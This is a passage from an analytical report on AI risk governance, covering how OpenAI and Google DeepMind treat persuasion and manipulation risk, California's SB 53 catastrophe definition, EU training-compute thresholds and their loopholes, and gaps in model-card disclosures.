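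OpenAI said it removed persuasion because many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-made content, and because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. It would instead address them by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse, including covert influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as a decision that mass manipulation and disinformation were no longer a critical risk. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks, though he added that other laboratories did some of the same things.

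OpenAI would no longer specifically evaluate new models for persuasion. Its promise to publish results for tracked categories when it makes a major release also no longer covered persuasion, so outsiders lost a rating they could have followed from model to model. A later model might be far more persuasive than the ones rated medium, and no threshold in the framework would stop its release.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical level for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The company now had to test for manipulation and write a safety case before releasing a model that reached this level. Its duty to tell others is much weaker, because it "aims" to share relevant information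 with governments if a model reaches any critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

The company still calls the manipulation level exploratory and says the research is at an early stage. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, because it expects the harm to come slowly and society to be able to defend itself. It has not set a lower, tracked level for manipulation, so a model whose manipulation does significant but not severe harm would not trigger anything.

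These two decisions are hard to explain by what each company could measure. OpenAI dropped its rating for persuasion, while Google DeepMind added manipulation even though it admitted that the science was young. Each company's view of how severe the harm could be seems to have mattered more, though outsiders can't tell how much other motives, such as cost or convenience, contributed.

In its legal framework of May 2026, OpenAI again names harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, because the EU code requires it. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but for manipulation it is "still in the early stages of developing an approach" and has defined no tiers.

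OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better for manipulation than testing beforehand. The argument has some merit, because an influence operation depends on fake accounts, an audience and a platform that spreads the messages, and a test of the model alone includes none of these. But relying on monitoring also means that nobody can tell from the framework how manipulative a model would have to be before OpenAI held it back. It is easier for lawmakers to make a company name a danger than to make it produce a useful measurement.

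### What counts as a catastrophe in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft.

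When OpenAI restates the statute's harm threshold in its legal framework, it mentions more than 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage but omits serious injuries. Injuries may still count because OpenAI's definition of systemic risk is open-ended, but an accident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the statute's threshold and not the one OpenAI states.

Both versions have trouble with harm that is spread thinly across many people. If an assistant gave slightly wrong tax advice to 20 million people and each lost $100, the total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold, but the largest loss in any one conversation would be $100. If the same 20 million people asked a chatbot about their symptoms and its mistakes raised each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, about 200 people would die, four times the number in the law, but they would die in separate places and over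 many months.

A lawyer might argue that all these losses come from one incident, the release of a faulty update. Even if a court agreed, the harm would not meet the definition, however many victims there were, because bad advice is not among the kinds of conduct it covers.

OpenAI's framework leaves out such harms for a different reason. It has no single-incident rule, so if a billion people ran the same 1-in-100,000 risk, the 10,000 resulting deaths would count as "thousands". But OpenAI also requires that the harm take effect at once or be impossible to remedy. Deaths that build up slowly from a fault engineers could correct would probably not meet that criterion.

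One practical argument for the single-incident rule is that an investigator can examine one cyberattack and work out what a model contributed. Each of the 200 deaths would have other possible causes, and nobody would find the pattern without comparing large groups of people. But the law doesn't require any company to make that comparison.

### Should the worst harms come first?

OpenAI defends its high bar by saying that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers a broad range of lesser harms. The effort that went into handling Astra strengthens this argument. OpenAI delayed training, built new tests and used a great deal of computing power on one danger. If it had to do the same for fifty dangers, it would either release almost nothing or do most of the work badly. It also makes sense to put irreversible harm first, because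 a company cannot undo a pandemic the way it can refund a customer for bad tax advice.

Defenders also argue that other laws deal with ordinary harms. The main example in the EU is the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess risks from illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children, among others. This list is much broader than the AI code's four risks, and Hacker and colleagues think it is better. The AI Act also has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, in areas such as education and the courts.

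Both laws leave gaps. The platform rules do not cover a chatbot outside a large platform or search engine. When a model is inside one, the AI Act generally presumes that a company that complies with the platform rules has met its duties on systemic risk, unless significant new risks emerge. Hacker and colleagues warn that this works only if somebody examines the model and the platform together. Otherwise one team checks the model for weapons and cyberattacks, another checks the platform for illegal posts, and neither checks for harmful material that the model makes and the platform spreads. The researchers cite Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent.

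The high-risk rules are not yet a substitute either. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. They add that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, do not necessarily count as high-risk, and they find that the Act does too little about the fairness of agents' decisions.

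The claim that other laws cover a harm therefore needs checking for each harm. The argument for giving severe harms priority is stronger, but it supports doing more about those harms and doesn't show that a company should do nothing formal about the rest. Google DeepMind's tracked levels, which carry lighter duties for less extreme harm, are a modest example of a middle course. Hacker and colleagues make a similar point about the law. They accept that legislators may want to limit the heaviest duties to a few models, to spare small firms or save enforcement effort. But they want the law to state this as a choice about whom to regulate, instead of defining systemic risk so that only the most advanced models can pose it.

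### Who writes the list

OpenAI took persuasion off its list of dangers by revising its own policy. Manufacturers lobbied over what they had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory, but the government wrote that list, so a manufacturer could not remove a chemical by changing its own policy.

AI companies named dangers before governments did. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This helps to explain why the legal lists look so much like the corporate ones. Companies began with the dangers that their own researchers worried about and thought they could test for, and legislators who needed workable categories could take them from the companies.

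Company lists have advantages. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, well before any of its models came near the Critical level for cyberattacks, so it already had a definition when Astra arrived. Government lists can be slow and arbitrary, as the inventory's first list of chemicals was. The EU's drafters also removed discrimination from the list of mandatory risks.

The EU code combines the two systems. Outside experts drafted it, companies took part in the negotiations, and each provider decides whether to sign. A provider that has signed cannot drop any of the four risks and still rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. This is why OpenAI's legal framework includes manipulation, while the one it wrote for itself still leaves out persuasion. Campaigners can press the Commission and their members of parliament to put discrimination back on the European list,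 but they have to convince OpenAI to restore persuasion to its own framework.

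## Who has to report: training compute thresholds

A developer has to assess the dangers a law lists only if the law covers its model. The European Union and California both determine which models are covered largely by a training compute threshold. Like the pounds of solvent a factory uses, training compute is an input, although the laws exist to limit harm.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and researchers have found that the improvement follows fairly regular "scaling laws". According to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, this appealed to regulators because they could roughly predict how capable a new model would be from the resources its developer put in. They could also track who was building one, because a large training run needs scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Only a few rich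 companies could afford such runs, so the rules would not burden small firms or ordinary users.

A developer can also estimate compute before it has a model to test. For a standard large language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training run. The 6 reflects the arithmetic of training. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For two models that each train on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

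- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 405 billion parameters: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls between the two models' training compute. The smaller model would cross it if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

Alternatively, a developer can calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 chips that can each do 989 trillion operations a second would take about 23 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Few organisations have that many chips available. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, put the cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP at around $100 million.

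The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and it accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. A developer could honestly estimate 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that actually takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. To limit such mistakes, the Commission expects developers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute during and after training.

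### The thresholds in December 2026

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption.

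The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* lists some of the criteria, including the model's size, its test results and how widely people use it in the EU.

These duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

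Governments have disagreed about where the threshold should be. France and Germany reportedly wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary (European Commission, *Article 51*). But in April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update, even though tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

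Raising the threshold would keep the list of covered models short, but it could also exempt models that are no safer than before. If the Commission moved it to 10^26, the model with 405 billion parameters would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, even though the model had not changed. This follows from how the law defines "high-impact". The Commission says the term does not refer to a fixed level of capability, so the standard rises as the best models improve. A rising standard makes sense if governments want to know what is new at the frontier, but less sense for a danger such as help with a biological weapon, which does not shrink because a better model exists.

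California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have combined 10^26 FLOP with a training cost above $100 million. The governor vetoed it in 2024. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, he questioned whether the law should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. SB 53 kept the compute threshold but replaced the training cost threshold with one for company revenue. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore train a model well above 10^26 FLOP without taking on the heaviest duties.

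New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has already opened registration for large developers and that its law also uses a $500 million revenue test. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Executive Order 14110 set a federal reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

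The example model with 405 billion parameters is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Its developer would have to assess systemic risks in the EU but would have no obligations for that model under California's SB 53. In this narrow sense, the choice of threshold determines who gets governed. But politics played a large part in that choice, as the French and German campaign shows.

### Building on compute that somebody else used

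A company can get a capable model without doing all the training behind it. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar ways of reusing models can cut the compute needed to as little as a tenth. They admit that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure compute savings, and many of the models they cite are small and old by today's standards.

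The Commission's guidelines say that a developer need not count the compute that went into training the teacher. It does have to count the compute used to generate training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. Suppose the model with 405 billion parameters writes 1 trillion tokens for a student with 8 billion parameters, which trains on those and 14 trillion others. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the total is:

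| | FLOP | Counts towards the student's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Generating 1 trillion tokens | 8.1 × 10^23 | Yes, if the data stays private |
| Training the student | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Student's official total | 1.5 × 10^24 | |

The official total is less than a sixth of the EU threshold, even though the student depends on a teacher well above it. If the company published the generated text, the total would fall by about half. If instead the teacher wrote all 15 trillion tokens and the company kept them private, generating them would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and push the student over the threshold.

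Pistillo and Villalobos also describe how a company could train a huge teacher model, never release it and sell only the student. EU law may cover some of these cases. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model can count as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it sells. The guidelines also treat a developer's later work on its own model as part of the same model. Neither rule clearly settles the status of a student that has its own large training run.

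Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on extra data, raises a similar problem. In the EU, a developer must count its own fine-tuning toward the total. But a different company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the model with 405 billion parameters, a third is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use more than 10^25 FLOP to modify this model without crossing the one-third limit, although using the same amount to train a new model would bring it under the rules.

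Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a law firm's summary, describes a fallback for companies that cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute. If the original model already poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that does not know this model's training compute would face a limit almost four times stricter than one that does.

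Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower limit for the United States, under which fine-tuning would count once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. They based this on a 2022 study of how a language model's error falls as compute grows. The error varied randomly by about 1%, so they took 2% as the smallest improvement anyone could confidently detect. Error was roughly inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.15. Cutting it by 2% therefore takes (1/0.98)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more, which they rounded up to 15%.

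The calculation is a reasonable way to identify retraining that someone has labelled as fine-tuning, but it is of little use for detecting small, targeted changes. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, and that can be enough to remove a model's built-in safeguards.

### Capability bought after training

A company or user can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute on each request. The model might reason for longer, or attempt a problem a thousand times and keep the best answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. By this estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute should perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or about 10^27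 FLOP. Its training compute would be a tenth of the EU threshold, but it would perform like a model above California's.

Pistillo and Villalobos find that the gains from more inference compute usually level off sooner than this. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can replace about 100 times more training compute, after which further increases add little. Mathematics and coding are exceptions, where up to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. The coding exception matters because cyberattacks depend on coding.

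Cost limits this route, because a company that spends 10,000 times as much on every answer cannot serve many customers. But Ord points out that somebody could spend that much on a small number of important tasks. For example, an attacker who wants to break into one network might need only a few good answers.

In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU AI Act, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary code for frontier AI, and found that none of them tied a duty to inference. The review did not cover the laws in California, New York or Illinois. However, once a model has crossed the EU threshold, its developer has to keep assessing and reducing risks for as long as the model is in use, however much inference people run on it. The EU also counts some inference during training, such as the compute a developer uses to generate private data. This leaves a gap for models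 that start below the threshold and become much more capable in use.

Caputo and Ord both wrote when reports suggested that larger training runs were producing disappointing results, and they worried that training compute would stop tracking capability. But the number of models expected to cross the EU threshold in 2026 suggests that developers kept increasing training compute as well as inference compute. The best models probably exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the inference gap is likely to matter more for models trained with less compute, especially those that anyone can download and run with as much compute as they can afford.

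### Harms that do not depend on scale

Some harms do not require an advanced model. One of the Commission's worked examples is an image generator with 1 billion parameters that took about 10^23 FLOP to train, a hundredth of the EU threshold and a thousandth of California's. A nudification app, which turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake sexual image, does not need a larger model. No realistic compute threshold would catch such apps without also catching many harmless image tools.

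The EU dealt with nudification apps by a different route, banning them from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The new provisions, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibit systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

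The ban applies to models of any size. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that it covers systems sold for nudification and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it. Without the second part, a company could sell a general image tool and ignore what people did with it.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council of the EU and the European Parliament added it during 2026. Lawmakers imposed a duty and a penalty without first having a metric for the harm, as the political account of disclosure predicts. The ban is only days old, so nobody can yet tell how well authorities will enforce it.

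Other harms grow with the number of users. If the model with 70 billion parameters gave poor medical advice to 100 million people while the larger one served a few hundred researchers, the EU would still presume systemic risk only for the larger one. The Commission could designate the smaller model, since use across the EU is among the criteria, but it would first have to conclude that the model's capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models. No rule would automatically require the Commission to make that assessment.

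### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these gaps. They see a threshold as a first filter that selects a few models, which are then tested to find out how dangerous they are. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models that seemed to be above 10^25 FLOP, while the website Hugging Face listed more than a million models. A regulator can closely examine 20 models but not a million. Ansari, who criticises current rules for ignoring inference, still considers thresholds a useful way to screen models before other checks.

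This is a good argument for having a threshold, but the later tests correct only one kind of mistake well. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has a strong incentive to present evidence and ask for an exemption, while the developer of a dangerous model below it does not have to run the tests that would reveal the danger. The Commission's panel of independent scientists can alert it to such a model, but only if the panel already has a reason to suspect the model is dangerous.

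Researchers have proposed several repairs, and laws already contain parts of some of them.

| Repair | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count fine-tuning above 15% of the original compute | Retraining labelled as fine-tuning | Cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards |
| Lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models | The student at 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Smaller students |
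| Cover every student of a teacher above the threshold | Students of any size | Students of a teacher just below it |
| Add heavy inference to the training total | Weaker models amplified in use | Private users who run downloaded models |
| Use capability tests | Small models with dangerous skills | Skills that nobody tests for |
| Use the number of users | Mistakes spread across many people | A dangerous model with few users |

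Lowering the threshold for particular techniques is the easiest of these options to add to existing law. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest an EU threshold of 10^24 FLOP for distilled models. They suggest 5 × 10^24 FLOP or lower for model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and so saves 20% to 76% of the compute. At the end of 2024, fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP, which is still few enough to oversee. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that this number could grow quickly because distillation takes little compute.

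Inference compute is harder to include in a threshold. Ord argues that compute thresholds regulate models as dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone used the model. The same model could fall below the limit when answering a simple question and above it when solving a hard coding problem. He suggests that a law might cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, plus models above perhaps 10^24 whose developers trained them to benefit from heavy inference. Regulators could then apply the test to the model itself again, but the rule would be more complex and it would be less clear who is covered. It would also cover many reasoning models that pose no unusual danger.

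Cloud companies could monitor inference instead, since they already run much of it. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 rely on technology commercial providers already use. None was adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that ran the model itself. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run.

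Capability triggers would come closest to what the EU law is meant to cover, because the law defines its category by capability and uses compute only to presume that a model belongs in it. The Commission can already add benchmarks to the criteria. But a capability trigger requires testing, so lawmakers would still need a rule about which models to test. One option would be a short standard test for every model above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough guide to what counts as general-purpose. This would cost much more in total than counting operations, and its reliability would depend on the quality of the test.

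The EU's Digital Services Act, which has a user threshold, is a precedent for a trigger based on users. A similar rule for AI would suit harms such as wrong medical advice or biased answers, where the damage depends on how many people rely on the model. It would come too late for a model that could help somebody make a weapon as soon as it is released. Nobody knows how many users a model will have until people start using it, while its developer can estimate training compute months earlier. A law could use both triggers, each for the harms it suits.

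Any compute threshold also relies heavily on companies to report their compute correctly. In November 2026, the research and advocacy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They warned that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to develop ways to check what companies report about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

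## What developers leave blank: model cards

Customers and officials usually rely on the test results that a developer publishes with a model, because running their own tests takes time and computing power. Those results appear in a model card or system card, and the developer largely decides what to include.

### A form designed for narrow models

Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented the model card at a conference in January 2019. Their template has nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They wanted results for single groups and for combinations of groups, such as older men.

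"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that an overall accuracy score would have hidden. Another sample card compares two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better.

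Developers could adapt the sections of a model card and did not have to reveal trade secrets. Mitchell and colleagues admitted that a card's accuracy depends on "the integrity of the creator(s)" and also recommended outside audits. Their template had no field for energy use or carbon emissions, and information about data labelers' pay belonged in a separate document about the dataset.

### How the form changed

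The standard model card on Hugging Face came to include a section on environmental impact. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 32,111 model cards on the site in October 2022. Only about 43% of models had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Most of the cards (74.3%) had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. Even the cards with test results tended to give one score for the whole test, without the breakdown by group that was the point of the original proposal. Only 639 cards (2.0%) covered environmental impact, and automated model-building tools had apparently written 542 of those sections, leaving 97 that a person may have written. Developers did publish emissions when software calculated them, so some sections may be blank because of the effort needed to fill them in.

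It is unclear whether writing a detailed model card brings developers more downloads. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16 models but did not change significantly in a comparison group. For the other 26 models, the new cards made no clear difference.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar imbalance in a more recent sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. Roughly 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why the model produces its answers. The figure for evaluation is much higher than in the earlier study, but this does not show that practice improved, because the two studies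 chose and scored cards differently.

The large laboratories now often publish system cards. These have grown to include the tests that the laboratories' safety frameworks require for severe dangers such as cyberattacks. Breakdowns of results by group have fared worse, partly because they suit a single-purpose model such as a smile detector better than a chatbot. Raman, Shen and colleagues point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that fairness depends on how people use a model, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know all the uses in advance. The same model might sort job applications for one customer and summarise court transcripts for another.

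### What 186 release reports contain

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on what developers leave out. It covers 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders, and scores each from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of social impact.

A report scored 0 on bias if it didn't mention it, 1 if it vaguely remarked that the model might be biased, 2 if it gave a concrete result such as a benchmark score, and 3 if it also explained the test well enough for readers to understand. The scale for environmental impact was more lenient. A developer could score 1 just for naming its chips and the length of the training run, since others could use those details to estimate its energy use.

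| Kind of impact | Release reports that left it out | Outside evaluations found |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and content moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

The last row covers the people who label training data and filter out violent or abusive material. Only 15 of the 186 reports (8.06%) mentioned their work.

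Developers averaged 0.77 across the seven subjects, and outsiders averaged 2.64. This comparison makes outsiders look somewhat better than they are, because a developer's report got a zero for every subject it left out, while an outside study of bias did not get a zero for ignoring privacy.

The release reports averaged about 0.56, and two-thirds of their scores were zeros, so developers averaged roughly 1.7 on the subjects they did address. (The 0.77 is higher probably because it includes later reports, which tended to be fuller.) Most of the gap between 0.77 and 2.64 therefore seems to come from subjects that developers didn't address, though they also gave less detail on those they did.

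Scores varied widely by company. Google averaged 1.30 at release, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI scored zero on everything. Reuel and colleagues would also have given a zero to a developer that said it had not run a test, but they found none that did. A reader who finds nothing about privacy on a card therefore can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or withheld a result it disliked.

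Reporting on the environment has declined sharply. The average score fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Scores for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, but then recovered to 1.09. With so few models per quarter, one company can move the average, and newcomers that never reported much would lower it. But some companies also reported less than they had before. Meta described its tests for bias in detail for its early Llama models, then mentioned them only vaguely for the latest release in the study. The researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

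These scores measure whether a developer reported something and in how much detail, not whether the test was any good. A developer could get a 3 for describing a badly designed bias test in full. A low score also doesn't show that a model does more harm.

### Blank because nobody can measure it, or by choice

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who develop or evaluate models, five of them at for-profit companies. One of the five said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies report nothing about the environment, "a touchy subject", because they don't want to look bad. An interviewee who was asked about bias cited the political climate and said "it's something we downplay".

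Sensitive content gets the most attention. The interviewees said this is because it is easier to define and test than most other social impacts, and because companies worry about the embarrassment if a chatbot produces something offensive. The researchers found the ten interviewees through their own contacts, so this is not a representative sample of the industry. But the interviewees' accounts fit the pattern in the reports and suggest that a usable test matters most when a company also has a reason to publish the result.

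The researchers think privacy and labour go unreported because reliable methods are lacking, whereas environmental reporting declined because companies gave it lower priority. The environmental explanation is convincing, because companies had published such figures before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs reported that training its model took between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours and emitted between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The emissions range was too wide to be of much use, but a year later the company reported no figure.

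The explanation is weaker for labour. The psychological harm of reading violent material all day is hard to measure, but a company needs no new research to report what it pays people, where they work and what protections they have. If its contractors hold this information, it can require them to provide it. Privacy is a mixed case. Nobody can prove that a model will never reveal personal information from its training data, but researchers can try to extract it and publish how often they succeed, as many outsiders have.

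Bias is also a mixed case. If fairness depends on use, no single score can show that a general-purpose model is fair. But a developer could report how well its model understands different languages or accents. Raman and colleagues propose that developers disclose who is using their models, and that companies building products with those models test the products for fairness. This would fill some of the gap but move much of the work to companies that may know less about the model.

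*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives another way to judge how much companies could disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, including the energy, carbon and water behind the final training run and the treatment of data workers, none of which had a field on the original model card. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

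Part of the fall reflects changes to the index. The 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies, and the researchers gathered the information themselves for six companies that did not submit a report. Those changes also affect comparisons of a single company's scores, such as Meta's drop of 29 points and OpenAI's of 14. AI21's missing energy figures are stronger evidence of reduced disclosure, because the company had answered that question before.

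IBM's score is strong evidence that companies can report most of the 100 items. But the three highest scorers, including IBM, all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask for more documentation than people who use a free chatbot. Five of the largest developers, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. American factory executives behaved similarly when they tried to get off the lists of top polluters. If Wan and colleagues are right, a ranking can push companies away from the bottom without giving them a reason to report the remaining items.

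### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders can test for bias because it shows in a model's answers. Suppose researchers give a chatbot 1,000 job applications twice, changing only the applicants' names. If it recommends 300 people under one set of names and 240 under the other, they have found a disparity without the company's help.

Outsiders can't learn anything comparable about energy from a model's answers. A slow response might mean that the model did more computation, or just that the request waited in a queue. Outsiders also don't know how many chips the company used, how many customers shared them or where the electricity came from. Researchers can download an open model and measure its electricity use on their own machines, as Sasha Luccioni and colleagues have done, but most commercial models are closed. Even for an open model, researchers can't tell from these measurements how much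 energy the original training took.

Labour practices are even harder to check from outside. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that querying a model can't show whether its developer reported workers' pay accurately. The evidence has to come from the company or from people who know what happened. Journalists have reported that data workers in Kenya had traumatising tasks and no job security. The table shows zero partly because the researchers searched for peer-reviewed studies and leaderboards and did not count newspaper investigations. They found no formal evaluations, although people outside the companies had looked into working conditions.

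Outside tests of bias have limits too. They usually appear after people have started using a model, and concentrate on popular American and Chinese models. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a model saw the test questions during training, and none of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

### Optional and mandatory forms

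Model cards are optional, unlike the Toxics Release Inventory's form, but some AI disclosures are now mandatory. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. The EU AI Act also requires a summary, for which the European Commission has published a template. California has no standard format, so its summaries will be harder to compare.

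Shen and colleagues argue that a legal requirement is not enough, and they identify three fallacies in current policy.

Lawmakers often create a specification gap by asking for information that cannot achieve their aim. A developer can comply with AB 2013 by saying that its data includes personal information, but this doesn't tell a woman whether her medical history is included. She would need a way to search the training data, which neither law gives her. Both laws also omit pay for data workers, which Shen and colleagues want future laws to cover.

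Someone has to check what developers disclose in model cards, and Shen and colleagues use American food labels to show how badly enforcement can fail. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Descriptions of training data are harder to check than food labels because inspectors cannot reconstruct the data from the finished model.

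AB 2013 also names no agency to enforce it. The state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas the EU can impose fines in the millions. Admitting to the use of copyrighted books could cost a developer far more than the California penalty, because the books' authors may sue, so some developers will find it cheaper to give a vague answer.

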